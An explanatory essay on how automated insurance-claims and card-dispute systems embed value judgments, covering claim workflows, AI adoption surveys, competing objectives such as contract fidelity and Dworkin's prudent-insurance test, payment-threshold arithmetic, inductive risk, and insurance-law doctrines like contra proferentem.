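# Whose values should an AI system apply when it decides insurance claims and payments?

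## What does an automated claims or payment system decide?

Claims adjudication means deciding whether an insurance contract or a coverage rule requires payment of a claim, and how much. Insurers do it, and so do public programmes such as Medicare, the US government's health coverage for older people. Banks make a similar decision when a customer demands a card payment back. Insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual health plans, received about 496 million claims in 2024, according to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), an analysis of government data by the health policy research group KFF. Having people read every claim would cost too much, so software decides many claims outright and prepares others for a person to decide.

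Such software can make a wrongful denial, refusing to pay what the contract or rule requires, or a wrongful payment, paying what it does not require. Better information reduces both errors, but files are often incomplete and contract wording is often vague. Whoever builds or buys the system therefore has to accept some errors of one kind to avoid errors of the other, and has to decide what the vague words mean. These are value judgments, whether or not anyone writes them down. Most of the public evidence about them comes from health insurance in the United States and may not apply to car insurers, banks or other countries.

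### One medical claim

Suppose a driver hurts her knee in a collision and her surgeon recommends an operation. Her plan requires prior authorization, so the insurer decides before the operation whether it will pay. The surgeon's office sends in the diagnosis, the proposed procedure and the clinical notes. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on this work using a simulated insurer that follows the usual sequence. The insurer logs the request, checks the plan's policy, passes the file to a nurse and then to a physician where necessary, and issues a determination. The reviewers mostly ask whether the care is medically necessary, which requires it to be clinically appropriate.

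After the operation, the hospital submits a claim and the insurer runs more checks. It checks whether the plan covered the patient on that date and whether she has used up the benefit. It also checks what caused the injury, because after a collision another driver's insurer may owe the money, and some health insurers use AI to look for such cases. Then it checks whether the plan covers this operation or excludes it as cosmetic or experimental, and whether the surgeon got the authorization. If the claim passes, the insurer works out the amount from the billing codes, the price it has agreed with the hospital and the share the patient must pay.

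The patient then gets a notice, usually called an Explanation of Benefits. If the insurer has refused the claim, she can appeal to the insurer and then, for some kinds of claim, to an independent reviewer.

The order of the checks affects what anyone can later learn about a denial. KFF points out that an insurer may stop at the first failed check. If the hospital misspells the patient's name, the insurer may record an unidentified member and never check whether she needed the operation. Once the hospital corrects the name, the claim may fail again for a different reason.

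### One disputed card payment

Suppose the same woman orders an $80 knee brace online and it never arrives. She asks the bank that issued her card for her money back. This is a payment dispute, a customer's demand for money back after an unauthorised, mistaken, fraudulent or unsatisfactory payment.

The bank checks that the account is hers and that she complained in time. It then categorizes the complaint, because a stolen card, a double charge and a missing parcel call for different evidence. It may temporarily credit her account. If the complaint looks valid, the bank reverses the payment through the card network, and the merchant can accept the loss or contest it with evidence such as a delivery record. The bank weighs the merchant's response, and if the two sides still disagree, the card network can rule on the case.

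The steps resemble those of the medical claim, but when a bank wrongly refunds the $80, one merchant who did send the brace often bears the loss. If an insurer pays a claim it did not owe, everyone in the plan shares the cost, so each person loses little.

### The parties and what they want

The claimant wants to be paid soon and without much paperwork. The insurer wants to control its costs, but it also has to keep its customers and stay within the law. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes insurers as having incentives both to speed up approvals and to make denials cheaper. In many American workplaces, the insurer only administers the plan and the employer pays the claims, so the insurer runs the software while the employer's money is at stake.

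The members of an insurance pool pay for one another's claims through their premiums or taxes. They want the plan to refuse claims it does not owe, since they bear the cost, but they will also file future claims themselves.

Doctors and hospitals want payment for their work and less time on forms. Their own software is not neutral either. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) notes that AI-generated records of patient visits can let providers assign billing codes with higher rates. A merchant in a card dispute wants to keep the sale.

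Software vendors want insurers to buy their products, which they advertise as faster and more accurate. Vendors have much influence over how claims systems work because most insurers do not build everything themselves. Regulators want insurers to obey insurance law. *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026) sets out the state regulators' position that existing law applies whether a human or an algorithm makes the decision.

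### Three kinds of system

The oldest kind of system follows coded rules. A programmer writes an instruction such as "if this procedure has no authorization number, deny", and the computer carries it out. The same file gets the same answer every time, and anyone with access to the code can see why. Coded rules can still cause harm. The US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of denying claims automatically and in bulk, without individually assessing medical necessity. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI, according to KFF. The settlement set up a fund to compensate patients for improper denials.

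With a predictive model, a developer instead gives a statistical program many past claims and their outcomes, and the program finds patterns that link the two. For a new claim it produces a score, such as the probability that a reviewer would approve the claim or that it is fraudulent. Someone has to choose what happens at each score. Since nobody wrote the patterns down as rules, it can be hard to say why a particular claim scored badly, and Mello and colleagues observe that this makes a denial difficult to challenge as unreasonable.

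Language models are programs that learn to read and write from very large amounts of text. In claims work, they can go through a surgeon's notes, find the relevant page of the plan's policy and draft a recommendation. Chen and colleagues tested how well AI agents built on such models could take a case from start to finish, guided by a handbook of 1,290 documents. The best agent on the insurer's tasks, running Claude Opus 4.6, completed 41% of attempts correctly. That score is dated, since newer models have replaced the ones tested, but the experiment still suggests that the agents' decisions depended on the handbook. When the researchers removed the part covering insurers' and providers' procedures, the success rate of another model, GPT-5.5, fell from 32% to 17% on the insurer's tasks.

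Insurers combine three kinds of system. A language model may pull the diagnosis from a scanned letter, a predictive model may score the request, and a coded rule may then approve it or send it to a nurse.

The kind of system affects how an auditor can check what it does. An organisation's stated policy is the set of rules and aims that it says its system follows. With coded rules, an auditor can compare this policy with the code line by line. Predictive models and language models also have learned behaviour, which is the pattern of decisions that results from their training, whether or not anyone intended it. An auditor has to run cases through the system and look at the results to find that pattern.

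### How widely insurers use them

The best count of health insurers using AI comes from the newest survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the chief insurance regulators of the US states. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 93 companies responded, most of them large. NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* reports that 78 used AI somewhere in the business, but only 31 had it in production for claims adjudication and 18 for prior authorization.

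Published percentages for the same survey answers vary a lot. Of the 93 companies, 31, or a third, used AI for claims adjudication. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) gives 62%, which leaves out the 43 companies with no plans for AI in that area. Mello and colleagues report 44%, which matches the survey's counts only if it includes the companies that expected to start within a year.

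Many more insurers reported AI that approves requests than AI that denies them. Among the 76 companies selling individual coverage, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, and 29 of those had it in production. Only nine were using, planning or exploring it for denial, with four in production. In the same survey, 54 of 84 companies said that none of their AI acts without human intervention. That figure deserves some caution, because one company fairly objected that the question did not say whether to count decisions or weigh them by impact, and because a person who signs off on a machine's recommendation may not be exercising judgment. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes a draft guide that tells state examiners to ask whether the reviewer has real authority to reverse a decision and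 whether reversals actually happen.

A larger problem with the survey is that its definition of AI leaves out scorecards and other fixed rules, so a company that denies thousands of claims a day using coded rules could truthfully report that it uses no AI in claims. The draft guide would likewise let regulators exclude rule-based systems from their questions. Counts of AI use therefore understate how much of claims work is automated.

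AI is nearly as common in other lines of insurance. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC survey* reported that 135 of 193 car insurers in an earlier NAIC survey used AI in claims. More recent figures cover insurers in general and are not specific to claims. *AI now mainstream at North American insurers* (Recamara, 2026) reported a finding by the rating agency Moody's that two-thirds of North American insurers and brokers had AI in production across core operations. In an April 2026 survey by another rating agency, AM Best, the share actively using AI across core business areas was 41%. None of these surveys covers banks' handling of card disputes.

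Insurers mainly hope to gain speed. Most requests are straightforward. Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of Medicare, approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026). A machine that approves the obvious cases immediately spares those patients a wait and leaves reviewers more time for the hard ones. The argument is sound, but there is little public data on how often this happens. Among the companies in the AM Best survey that had put AI in place, 63% reported a small improvement in workforce productivity and satisfaction, and 11% reported a significant one. Those are benefits to the insurer, and they don't show whether claimants got better decisions.

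Consistency is the other attraction of automation, but it depends on the kind of system. Coded rules treat identical claims the same way every time, even when the rules are wrong, while language models may not. Chen and colleagues ran every task three times. Claude Opus 4.6 got 40% of the insurer-side tasks right on all three runs, almost the same as its average for a single run. GPT-5.5 averaged 32% on a single run but got only 12% right on all three, so for many files the result depended on the run.

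### Where values enter

A claims system reflects values in what it predicts or rewards, how it weighs wrongful payments against wrongful denials, how it interprets unclear wording, and how much effort it requires of claimants.

Developers rarely train a predictive model to predict what the contract requires, because no database records that. They use a related target instead, such as the insurer's past decisions, and the model learns to imitate those decisions, including any mistakes. KFF cites a well-known example from a neighbouring field, in which algorithms used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their need for care. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less, and this choice of target led the algorithms to greatly underestimate their needs, whether or not anyone intended it.

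The relative weight given to wrongful payments and wrongful denials is clearest in the payment threshold, the probability of coverage above which the system pays a claim. The design of the process reflects it too. One insurer told the NAIC that it had designed a model to approve requests automatically or pass them to a human for normal review, but never to deny them. Such a model can wrongly approve a request on its own but can't wrongly deny one. Patients whose requests it passes on still have to wait, and a human may still wrongly deny them.

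Many coverage rules contain unclear terms, and the most important is "medically necessary". Suppose a patient in a rehabilitation hospital can walk again but lives alone, up two flights of stairs, and the insurer must decide whether another week in the hospital is medically necessary. With a coded rule, the programmer settles the question in advance for every patient. A predictive model bases its answer on similar past patients, and Stanford Health Policy notes that tools of this sort rarely have data on the support a patient has at home. In effect, the stairs are ignored, although the policy may not exclude them. A language model can consider the stairs if the notes mention them, but it still has to apply some interpretation of "necessary".

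Effort is the easiest of the four to overlook because it looks like administration. On HealthCare.gov in 2024, medical necessity accounted for only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for denying in-network claims, according to KFF. Administrative reasons, such as missing information, duplicate claims and late filing, made up 25%, and another 36% fell under "other". The mix varies by insurer. A missing prior authorization or referral accounted for 9% of reasons overall but 97% at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Arizona. These are counts of reasons, not patients, since one claim can be denied several times and still end in payment. But each denial leaves somebody with work to do, and patients appeal fewer than 1% of denied claims. When a document is missing, an insurer can program its system either to deny the claim and wait for the patient to sort it out, or to request the document from the hospital.

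## What could the system be told to aim at?

An objective is the result that people build, train, instruct or pay a system to achieve. A claims system needs one to settle what vague wording covers and to choose between paying and refusing when the file leaves doubt. The five main candidates are fidelity to the contract, lowest cost to the insurer, benefit to the claimant, benefit to the whole insurance pool, and the coverage a prudent person would have bought in advance. Some of these guide only one of the two decisions, so an insurer that adopts one may still need another objective for the other decision.

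A good test case is the rehabilitation patient described earlier, who lives alone up two flights of stairs and may need another week in the hospital.

### Fidelity to the contract

According to Feinman's *Delay, Deny, Defend*, a critical book about American car and home insurers, insurance adjusters, who assess claims, traditionally learned the maxim "We pay what we owe". On this view, the system should pay every claim the contract covers and refuse the rest, without favouring either side.

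Telling the system to apply the policy's terms has several advantages. The insurer based the premium on those terms, the customer accepted them, and an outsider can compare a decision with the document. It also keeps some large political questions out of claims decisions. If a plan covers too little, its sponsor or the legislature can change it, so nobody has to rely on software to correct it one patient at a time.

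But the contract often leaves the answer open. Feinman also points out that a policy can run to fifty pages of tiny type that few customers read, so what people think they bought may differ from what they signed. Even experts who read the terms sometimes disagree about them. For *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of language models on car, property and health claims, researchers in China divided each claim into small true-or-false questions, such as whether a customer had deliberately withheld information. Two pairs of claims experts answered the questions for a sample of the files, and the two experts in each pair agreed about 91% of the time. The researchers had generated those files so that every question had an answer. Real files, with missing and conflicting documents, would probably produce more disagreement.

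An insurer that wants fidelity to the contract also has to decide whether that means getting only the final decision right or also every question behind it. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 95% of the underlying questions correctly but got all of them right in only 37% of claims. It decided whether to pay in a separate step, and in 48% of claims that decision was right even though the model had misjudged at least one underlying question. An insurer that checks only outcomes can therefore miss misreadings of the contract that could affect later claims.

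For the rehabilitation patient, fidelity doesn't settle much. The policy promises medically necessary care and has no clause about stairs.

### Lowest cost to the insurer

A company could instead tell the system to spend as little as possible. This is a defensible aim, since lower costs can mean lower premiums and somebody has to resist the inflated bills that hospitals send. Some savings hurt nobody, such as those from catching a duplicate bill or reaching the same decision with less paperwork.

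Claims are by far an insurer's largest cost. Feinman, who teaches insurance law at Rutgers, observes in an article from the university that cutting them by even a few percentage points makes a huge difference to profit. American property and casualty insurers were paying about $250 billion in claims a year when his book came out, so a 1% cut would have saved them $2.5 billion. The easiest way to make such a cut is to refuse some claims that the company owes.

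Feinman reports that the consulting firm McKinsey, which helped the insurer Allstate redesign its claims process in the 1990s, described claims as a "zero-sum game" in which the company and the policyholder compete for the same dollars. Allstate maintains that the McKinsey documents show an effort to evaluate each claim promptly and fairly on its merits. A system that did treat claims as a zero-sum game would have no reason to distinguish valid claims from invalid ones, because paying a dollar costs the insurer the same whether or not it owes the money.

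Feinman gives two reasons why customers are less able to punish an insurer that behaved like this than a company in most other markets. A homeowner whose painter never turns up can hire another one, but a homeowner whose insurer refuses to pay for a fire can't then buy a policy elsewhere to cover it. Shoppers can also find out much more about the reliability of a television than about which insurer is more likely to pay. Competition therefore does little to correct the mistakes that a cost-cutting system would make.

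### Benefit to the claimant

The opposite instruction is to pay whenever payment would help the person asking. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described the ideal behind it, which he called the rescue principle, in The New York Review of Books in 1994. Under this principle, life and health come before all other goods, and nobody should go without necessary care because they are poor. It is appealing in claims work because the claimant is often ill, usually knows less about the policy than the insurer, and can't spread the loss over thousands of other people.

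Dworkin thought the principle was noble but almost useless for setting limits. A society that followed it would keep spending on medicine until another dollar bought no gain in health, and would have little left for schools, jobs or anything else that makes a longer life worth having. Once people reject that as absurd, they can't use the principle to work out how much to spend instead. The rehabilitation patient's case raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Another week would probably do some good, but so might the week after that. The same is true of most patients on the ward, and the other members of the plan would have to pay for all the extra weeks.

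A weaker version of this aim avoids the objection. A system can help claimants get everything they are owed under the contract, for example by asking the hospital for a missing document, without paying for anything the contract doesn't cover.

### Benefit to the whole pool

A natural compromise is to aim at whatever is best for the insurance pool as a whole. In *Why insurance AI strategy must start with outcomes*, Green interviews Birny Birnbaum, a longtime consumer representative at the state insurance regulators' association, who argues that insurers should choose their values before their tools. Birnbaum wants the technology to strengthen and broaden the risk pool, make insurance more affordable, and prevent losses. Green suggests that executives reviewing an AI project should ask who benefits if it works. A tool that collects documents for an adjuster can help both the insurer and the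 customer, while one that only finds the most profitable customers helps the insurer and may leave other people with fewer options.

It's less clear how a system with this aim should treat a doubtful claim. Its designers should compare the costs of rules rather than of single payments, because software applies the same rule to every similar claim. In a pool of 100,000 people, one wrongful payment of $1,000 costs each member one cent, whereas a wrongful denial leaves one member with the entire $1,000. Since people buy insurance to spread losses, this difference seems to be a strong argument for generosity. But if one member in ten files such a claim each year, paying all of them costs $10 million, or $100 per member.

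Cost-effectiveness is the most exact form of this objective. An analyst ranks treatments by the health they produce per dollar, and the plan pays for them from the top of the list until the money runs out. Dworkin (1993), in *Justice in the Distribution of Health Care*, describes an Oregon commission that tried this. Its computer ranked capping a tooth above removing an appendix, because the four or five thousand dollars spent on one appendectomy would cap a great many teeth and prevent a lot of toothache. People die of untreated appendicitis, so the commission changed its measures and produced a less implausible list.

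Defenders of cost-effectiveness can fairly reply that the first measures were bad and that any fixed budget implies some ranking. But better measures don't fully answer the objection, because the method still lets small benefits to many people together outweigh one person's life. Cost-effectiveness may be a reasonable way to design a plan, but a system that applied it to individual claims would refuse treatment that a member had already paid to insure, because the money would do more good elsewhere.

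Under a pool objective, the system might approve the rehabilitation patient's week in the hospital, since that may cost less than treating a fall on the stairs. It would need to know about the stairs to make that comparison.

### What a prudent person would have insured

Dworkin proposed asking what health insurance people would have bought before they knew who would get sick. He imagined a community where wealth is fairly distributed and everyone knows what good doctors know about the value, cost and side effects of treatments. Nobody, including the insurers, knows whether any particular person is more likely than anyone else to get a disease or have an accident. People there buy insurance in a free market, without subsidies. Dworkin argued that whatever they spent would be the right amount for that community, and that the resulting distribution of care would not be unjust. He concluded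 that real societies should try to guarantee the coverage that most of these people would buy.

In The New York Review of Books he considered what insurance a 25-year-old with average wealth and prospects would buy. A policy covering every treatment that might conceivably help would leave this person with no money for anything else. Almost nobody would insure for life support in a permanent vegetative state, because spending the money on the conscious part of their life would improve it whatever happened later. Most people would also decline to pay for expensive treatment that could add only four or five months in old age, but would want cheaper care to keep them comfortable. Nearly everyone would buy ordinary medical care, hospital treatment when necessary, and care for pregnant women and children.

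Dworkin was writing about President Clinton's health reform bill, which never became law. The bill guaranteed "necessary and appropriate" treatment and left a national board to decide what that meant. Dworkin offered his test as a guide for the board. "Medically necessary" is similarly vague, so an insurer could use the test to fill the gaps in its contracts. For the rehabilitation patient, the insurer would ask whether people of average means, not knowing whether they would ever live alone above two flights of stairs, would pay a little more each year to cover an extra week in such cases. They quite plausibly would, though they would probably not pay for an unlimited stay.

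Asking what insurance people would buy can give different answers from ranking treatments by cost-effectiveness. Long-term kidney dialysis works well but is very expensive. Adding up benefits across the population might lead to rejecting it, because the same money could bring small gains to many more people. In a reply to readers in The New York Review of Books, Dworkin wrote that a substantial majority might still think the premiums worth paying, since each person would care about their own survival in a way the total does not reflect.

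The best objections come from the same exchange, in which Bruce Smith, a psychologist, asked who decides what is prudent. He pointed out that most people give mental health coverage a low priority because they don't expect to need it, although a surprisingly large share of them will. Dworkin answered that officials would have to think on people's behalf, using the true risks and asking what people would want after reflection. He accepted that officials might then impose their own values. To restrain them, he recommended a varied membership for the board and public discussions, which reduce the danger but don't remove it.

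Jack Kleinman, a physician, objected that people want different things once they are sick. One of his patients, aged 39, had to choose between a treatment with a slim chance of success and one with none, and told him, "I'll do anything to live." Dworkin replied that choosing between medical care later and education or money now makes sense only from the perspective of youth, when a person still risks having too little of either. This is a good reason to design a plan from that perspective, but a less convincing answer to a patient who never made that choice.

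Dworkin himself also acknowledged that the test is speculative, because nobody lives in the imagined community. He added that copying one feature of a just society into an unjust one can backfire, for instance by making low-paid workers spend more on health coverage than they would have chosen to. A later article, *Dworkin's prudent insurance ideal*, revises the test to deal with failures in the health care market and with illness caused by injustice.

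The speculation also creates a practical problem for an automated system, because there are no records of choices made in the imagined community to train a model on. A language model could guess what people there would choose, but the insurer would then be relying on what the model treats as prudent. It would be safer for a panel of people to work out the answers for common cases and give them to the system as rules.

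### The payment threshold

No matter how an insurer interprets the contract, it will be unsure whether some claims are valid. The threshold for paying these claims follows from how much the insurer minds paying an invalid claim compared with refusing a valid one.

Let *p* be the probability that the contract covers the claim. Let *w* be the weight of a wrongful payment, meaning how bad the insurer considers that mistake to be, and let *d* be the weight of a wrongful denial. If the system pays, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *w*. If it denies the claim, the expected loss is *p* × *d*. Paying is the better choice when

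(1 − *p*) × *w* < *p* × *d*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *w* / (*w* + *d*).

Only the ratio of the weights matters, so doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged. Doctors have long used the same formula to decide when to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the treatment threshold as the harm of treatment divided by the sum of its harm and benefit.

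Suppose the driver with the injured knee submits a $1,000 claim for physiotherapy, and the system estimates a 60% chance that her plan covers it. The figures below, including the appeal rate and the cost of an appeal, are illustrative.

If the insurer gives wrongful payments and wrongful denials equal weight, the system pays any claim whose probability of being valid is above 0.5. For a $1,000 claim with a 0.6 probability of being valid, paying has an expected loss of 0.4 × $1,000, or $400, and denying has an expected loss of $600, so the system pays. If the insurer considers a wrongful denial three times as bad as a wrongful payment, perhaps because the patient bears the whole loss and may go without care, the threshold falls to 0.25 and the system pays many more doubtful claims.

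Now suppose the insurer counts only its own losses from mistakes. A wrongful payment costs it $1,000. A wrongful denial costs it something only if the patient appeals and wins. Say that one wrongful denial in ten leads to an appeal and that eight in ten of those appeals succeed, so the insurer reverses eight of every 100 wrongful denials. Each reversal costs $1,200 (the original $1,000 plus $200 in handling), so the average wrongful denial costs the insurer $96. The threshold is 1,000 / 1,096, or about 0.91. The expected loss from denying the physiotherapy claim falls to $57.60, and the system denies it.

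Even this calculation favours the claimant by treating the prompt payment of a valid claim as costing nothing. A system that simply minimises the cash going out counts the $1,000 payment as a cost whether or not the claim is valid. Denying a claim costs at most $96 on average, so the system denies every claim, including those it has identified as valid.

| What the system counts | Weight of a wrongful payment | Weight of a wrongful denial | When it pays |
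|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes equally | $1,000 | $1,000 | Probability of coverage above 0.5 |
| Wrongful denial as three times worse | $1,000 | $3,000 | Above 0.25 |
| Only the insurer's losses from mistakes | $1,000 | $96 | Above about 0.91 |
| All cash paid out | Does not apply | Does not apply | Never |

More appeals alone would not change the last row. If every wrongly denied patient appealed and eight in ten won, the average denial of a valid claim would cost $960, still less than $1,000. Extra damages could change it. At the original appeal rate, denying a certainly valid claim costs 0.08 × ($1,200 + *D*), where *D* is the extra amount the insurer must pay for each reversed denial. This reaches $1,000 when *D* is $11,300. For a claim with only an even chance of being valid, *D* would have to be $23,800. Courts in some places do award damages for bad-faith denials, and real appeal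 rates are often well below one in ten, but both points need evidence beyond this example.

Equal weights are not necessarily neutral, because the same $1,000 may matter far more to the patient than to the insurer. They have some support in law, since the court in *Tank v. State Farm* held that an insurer must give "equal consideration" to the interests of the person it insures, but equal consideration need not mean equal weights. People also adopt equal weights without noticing. The six models in *InsClaimBench* made the right decision to pay or refuse on 74% to 80% of claims, compared with about 97% for the human experts on their sample. That score counts wrongful payments and wrongful denials equally, so two models could both score 80% even if one refused too many claims and the other paid too many.

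A programmer can put a threshold into a coded rule in one line, but giving one to a language model may be harder. Liu and colleagues asked four models to classify 768 patients as having a high or low risk of diabetes, and told them how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse. A model that used this information should have answered "high" more readily as the weight on missed cases rose, and less readily as the weight on false alarms rose. That happened in only two of 12 combinations of model and wording. Both involved the larger models, which failed when the researchers rephrased the instruction. When the researchers gave no weights, every model leaned towards "high", wrongly flagging between 51% and 72% of the patients without diabetes. The models were fairly old and answered without reasoning step by step, and the task was not a claims decision, so current systems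 may do better. An insurer would still be wise to test whether changing the stated weights changes the decisions.

### Treating like claims alike

Equal treatment means that claims with the same relevant facts get the same result. It works as a constraint on whichever objective the insurer chooses, but it can't be the only objective, because a system that denies every claim also treats all claims equally.

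The $1,000 claim shows why a constraint is necessary. The $96 figure depends on how likely the patient is to appeal. If patients appeal half of their wrongful denials, each wrongful denial costs the insurer $480 on average, and the threshold is about 0.68. If they never appeal, a wrongful denial costs the insurer nothing, and the threshold rises to 1. So if two patients submit the same claim with an 80% chance of coverage, a system that counts only the insurer's losses will pay the one who tends to appeal and refuse the one who doesn't. A model trained to reduce costs could learn to do this without anyone deliberately programming it, if its data included anything that predicts appeals.

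The hard part is deciding which facts are relevant and what should be equal. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) gives one company's answer. Anterior's software recommends either approving a request or passing it to a human, and never recommends denial. The company considers the software fair if it is about equally accurate for different groups, even if their approval rates differ. It reasons that groups can have different medical needs, so approval rates alone can't establish whether the software is biased.

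The distinction is sensible, but the result depends on what counts as a correct answer. Anterior used requests that human reviewers had already decided. If those reviewers were stricter with one group than the evidence justified, software that copied them equally well for every group would pass the test and continue the unfairness. Someone also has to check the reviewers' decisions against the coverage rules.

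### Can experts set the threshold without making a value judgment?

An insurer might hope to avoid these arguments by letting its statisticians set the threshold. Philosophers of science have debated a similar hope for more than seventy years under the name of inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence.

Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when it is strong enough. That depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. For example, we should want to be very sure that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but we can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner added that the usual cutoffs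 in statistics, such as the 5% level, don't avoid the problem, because choosing one means choosing how often to accept being wrong.

In claims work, the hypothesis is that the contract covers the claim. Someone who calls it "proven" at 60% or 91% has made the kind of judgment Rudner described.

The best-known reply is Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and instead report probabilities, letting other people decide what to do. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a veterinarian to a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so no single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" can serve both. Both can use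 a probability, because each can weigh the consequences separately.

Rudner had anticipated this. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 60% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 60%, and so has made a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he admitted that this objection was among the most serious difficulties for his position, and that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

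Jeffrey's advice is good for claims systems, within limits. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) applies much the same idea to prior authorization. A doctor's request normally reaches the insurer with a diagnosis code, which hides how uncertain the diagnosis is. In the paper's example, the two diagnoses on the request account for only 70% of the probability, and the insurer doesn't see the rest. When the insurer's rule receives all the possible diagnoses, it calculates a risk of 5.57% and approves the request. The paper recommends passing on the probabilities and fixing the threshold in advance, so that an auditor can check the decision. Keeping the threshold separate from the probabilities also lets an insurer use one threshold for a $40 blood test and another for a transplant, or change a threshold when the law changes, without retraining the model.

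But the insurer has to pay the claim or refuse it, so somebody has to choose a probability threshold. More recent defences of value-free science therefore offer insurers little help. Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025) argue in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* that scientists can set standards of evidence by looking to the reliability of their methods, without appealing to social values. They may be right about what scientists should believe, but denying a claim is an action that affects a patient, and reliability alone can't determine how many wrongful denials are worth accepting to prevent one wrongful payment.

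The probability itself depends on earlier choices. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that values enter machine learning through developers' choices inside the model, as well as through the data and the final decision. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, similarly argues that building a model that sorts people into two categories involves minimising the inductive risk of its intended uses. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, thinks that some of these arguments move too quickly and that many design choices can be justified as ways to learn accurately from data, but he agrees that putting those justifications into practice brings in other values.

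When a contract uses a vague term such as "medically necessary", a system's estimate can mean several things. If the system reports a 60% chance that the extra week of rehabilitation is medically necessary, that could be the chance that the insurer's own reviewers would approve the week, that an independent doctor would, or that a court would order payment. These three probabilities may be quite different, and whoever picks one has partly chosen the system's objective.

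How accurate the probability needs to be also depends on the threshold. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) notes that a small error can matter more than a large one if only the small one moves a case across the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, reporting 0.45 as 0.55 changes the decision, but reporting 0.6 as 0.9 does not. A developer who wants to reduce bad decisions therefore has to know roughly where the threshold will be. The paper also examines how training a model on people's preferences between pairs of answers can distort probabilities that were accurate before. An insurer that updates its model but keeps the old threshold may unintentionally apply a different standard.

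A claims decision can reflect value judgments even if the clerk who follows the software's recommendation makes none. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, considers cases like this, including reliance on opaque algorithms, and argues that the values may belong to institutions or to people who acted in the past. An engineer or a manager chose the cutoff at some point, or left it at a default of 0.5, and the patient's claim depends on that choice.

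## Do the contract and the law already settle the question?

The contract and the law settle many of the choices an insurer's system would otherwise have to make, so an insurer could reasonably argue that the system only applies them and needs no values of its own. Courts have long had rules for unclear insurance terms, and legislatures and regulators have decided who bears the loss from many bad payments. But some of these rules deliberately favour one side, they vary with the type of coverage, and several depend on vague words.

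### Unclear terms count against the insurer

When an insurance term is ambiguous, American courts generally read it against the insurer that drafted it, a rule known as *contra proferentem*. The usual justification is that the insurer could have chosen clearer words, while the customer could only accept or refuse the policy as written. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 similarly gives consumers the most favourable of a term's possible meanings.

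The policyholder only has to show that her reading is reasonable, even if the insurer's is somewhat better. Suppose a claims system estimates a 60% chance that the insurer's reading of a clause is the more natural one. A system that follows the more likely meaning denies the claim. A court applying the rule would make the insurer pay if the policyholder's reading is also reasonable.

The rule in effect sets a low threshold for payment when the doubt is about what the policy's words mean, but not when it is about the facts, such as whether a homeowner started the fire himself. A system that reports a single probability of coverage combines the two kinds of doubt, so nobody can apply the rule to that number.

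Some courts use the rule only as a last resort, after looking at other evidence of what the parties meant, and some won't use it for a large company that negotiated its own policy. The rule can also make the insurance pool pay for coverage that the insurer never priced. The insurer should respond to that problem by rewriting the clause for next year rather than by denying this year's claims.

### What the policyholder reasonably expected

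Some courts protect policyholders even when the policy's wording is clear. Robert Keeton, a Harvard law professor, set out the classic version of this approach in a 1970 article, *Insurance Law Rights at Variance with Policy Provisions*. He argued that courts should honour the objectively reasonable expectations of people who buy insurance, even if a careful study of the policy would have shown those expectations to be wrong.

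A Minnesota case from 1985, *Atwater Creamery v. Western National*, shows the difference. The creamery's burglary insurance defined burglary as requiring visible marks of forced entry on the outside of the building, and the thieves left none. The definition was clear, so the creamery couldn't rely on the rule against the drafter. The state's supreme court ordered coverage anyway, because a business that buys burglary insurance would not expect its coverage to depend on whether the burglar left marks.

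Scholars disagree about how far this doctrine should go. In a 1981 article, Kenneth Abraham separated cases where the insurer had helped to create the policyholder's mistaken expectation from cases where courts imposed coverage they thought fair. The narrower version of the doctrine would protect policyholders only in the first kind of case. Daniel Schwarcz (2007) took a wider view and proposed treating a policy like a manufactured product, which can be defective in its design as well as its warnings. A court could then refuse to enforce a badly designed term even if the insurer had disclosed it.

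Few American courts apply Keeton's version in full, and many consider the policyholder's expectations only when a term is ambiguous. A national insurer therefore can't program one answer to the creamery's claim for every state.

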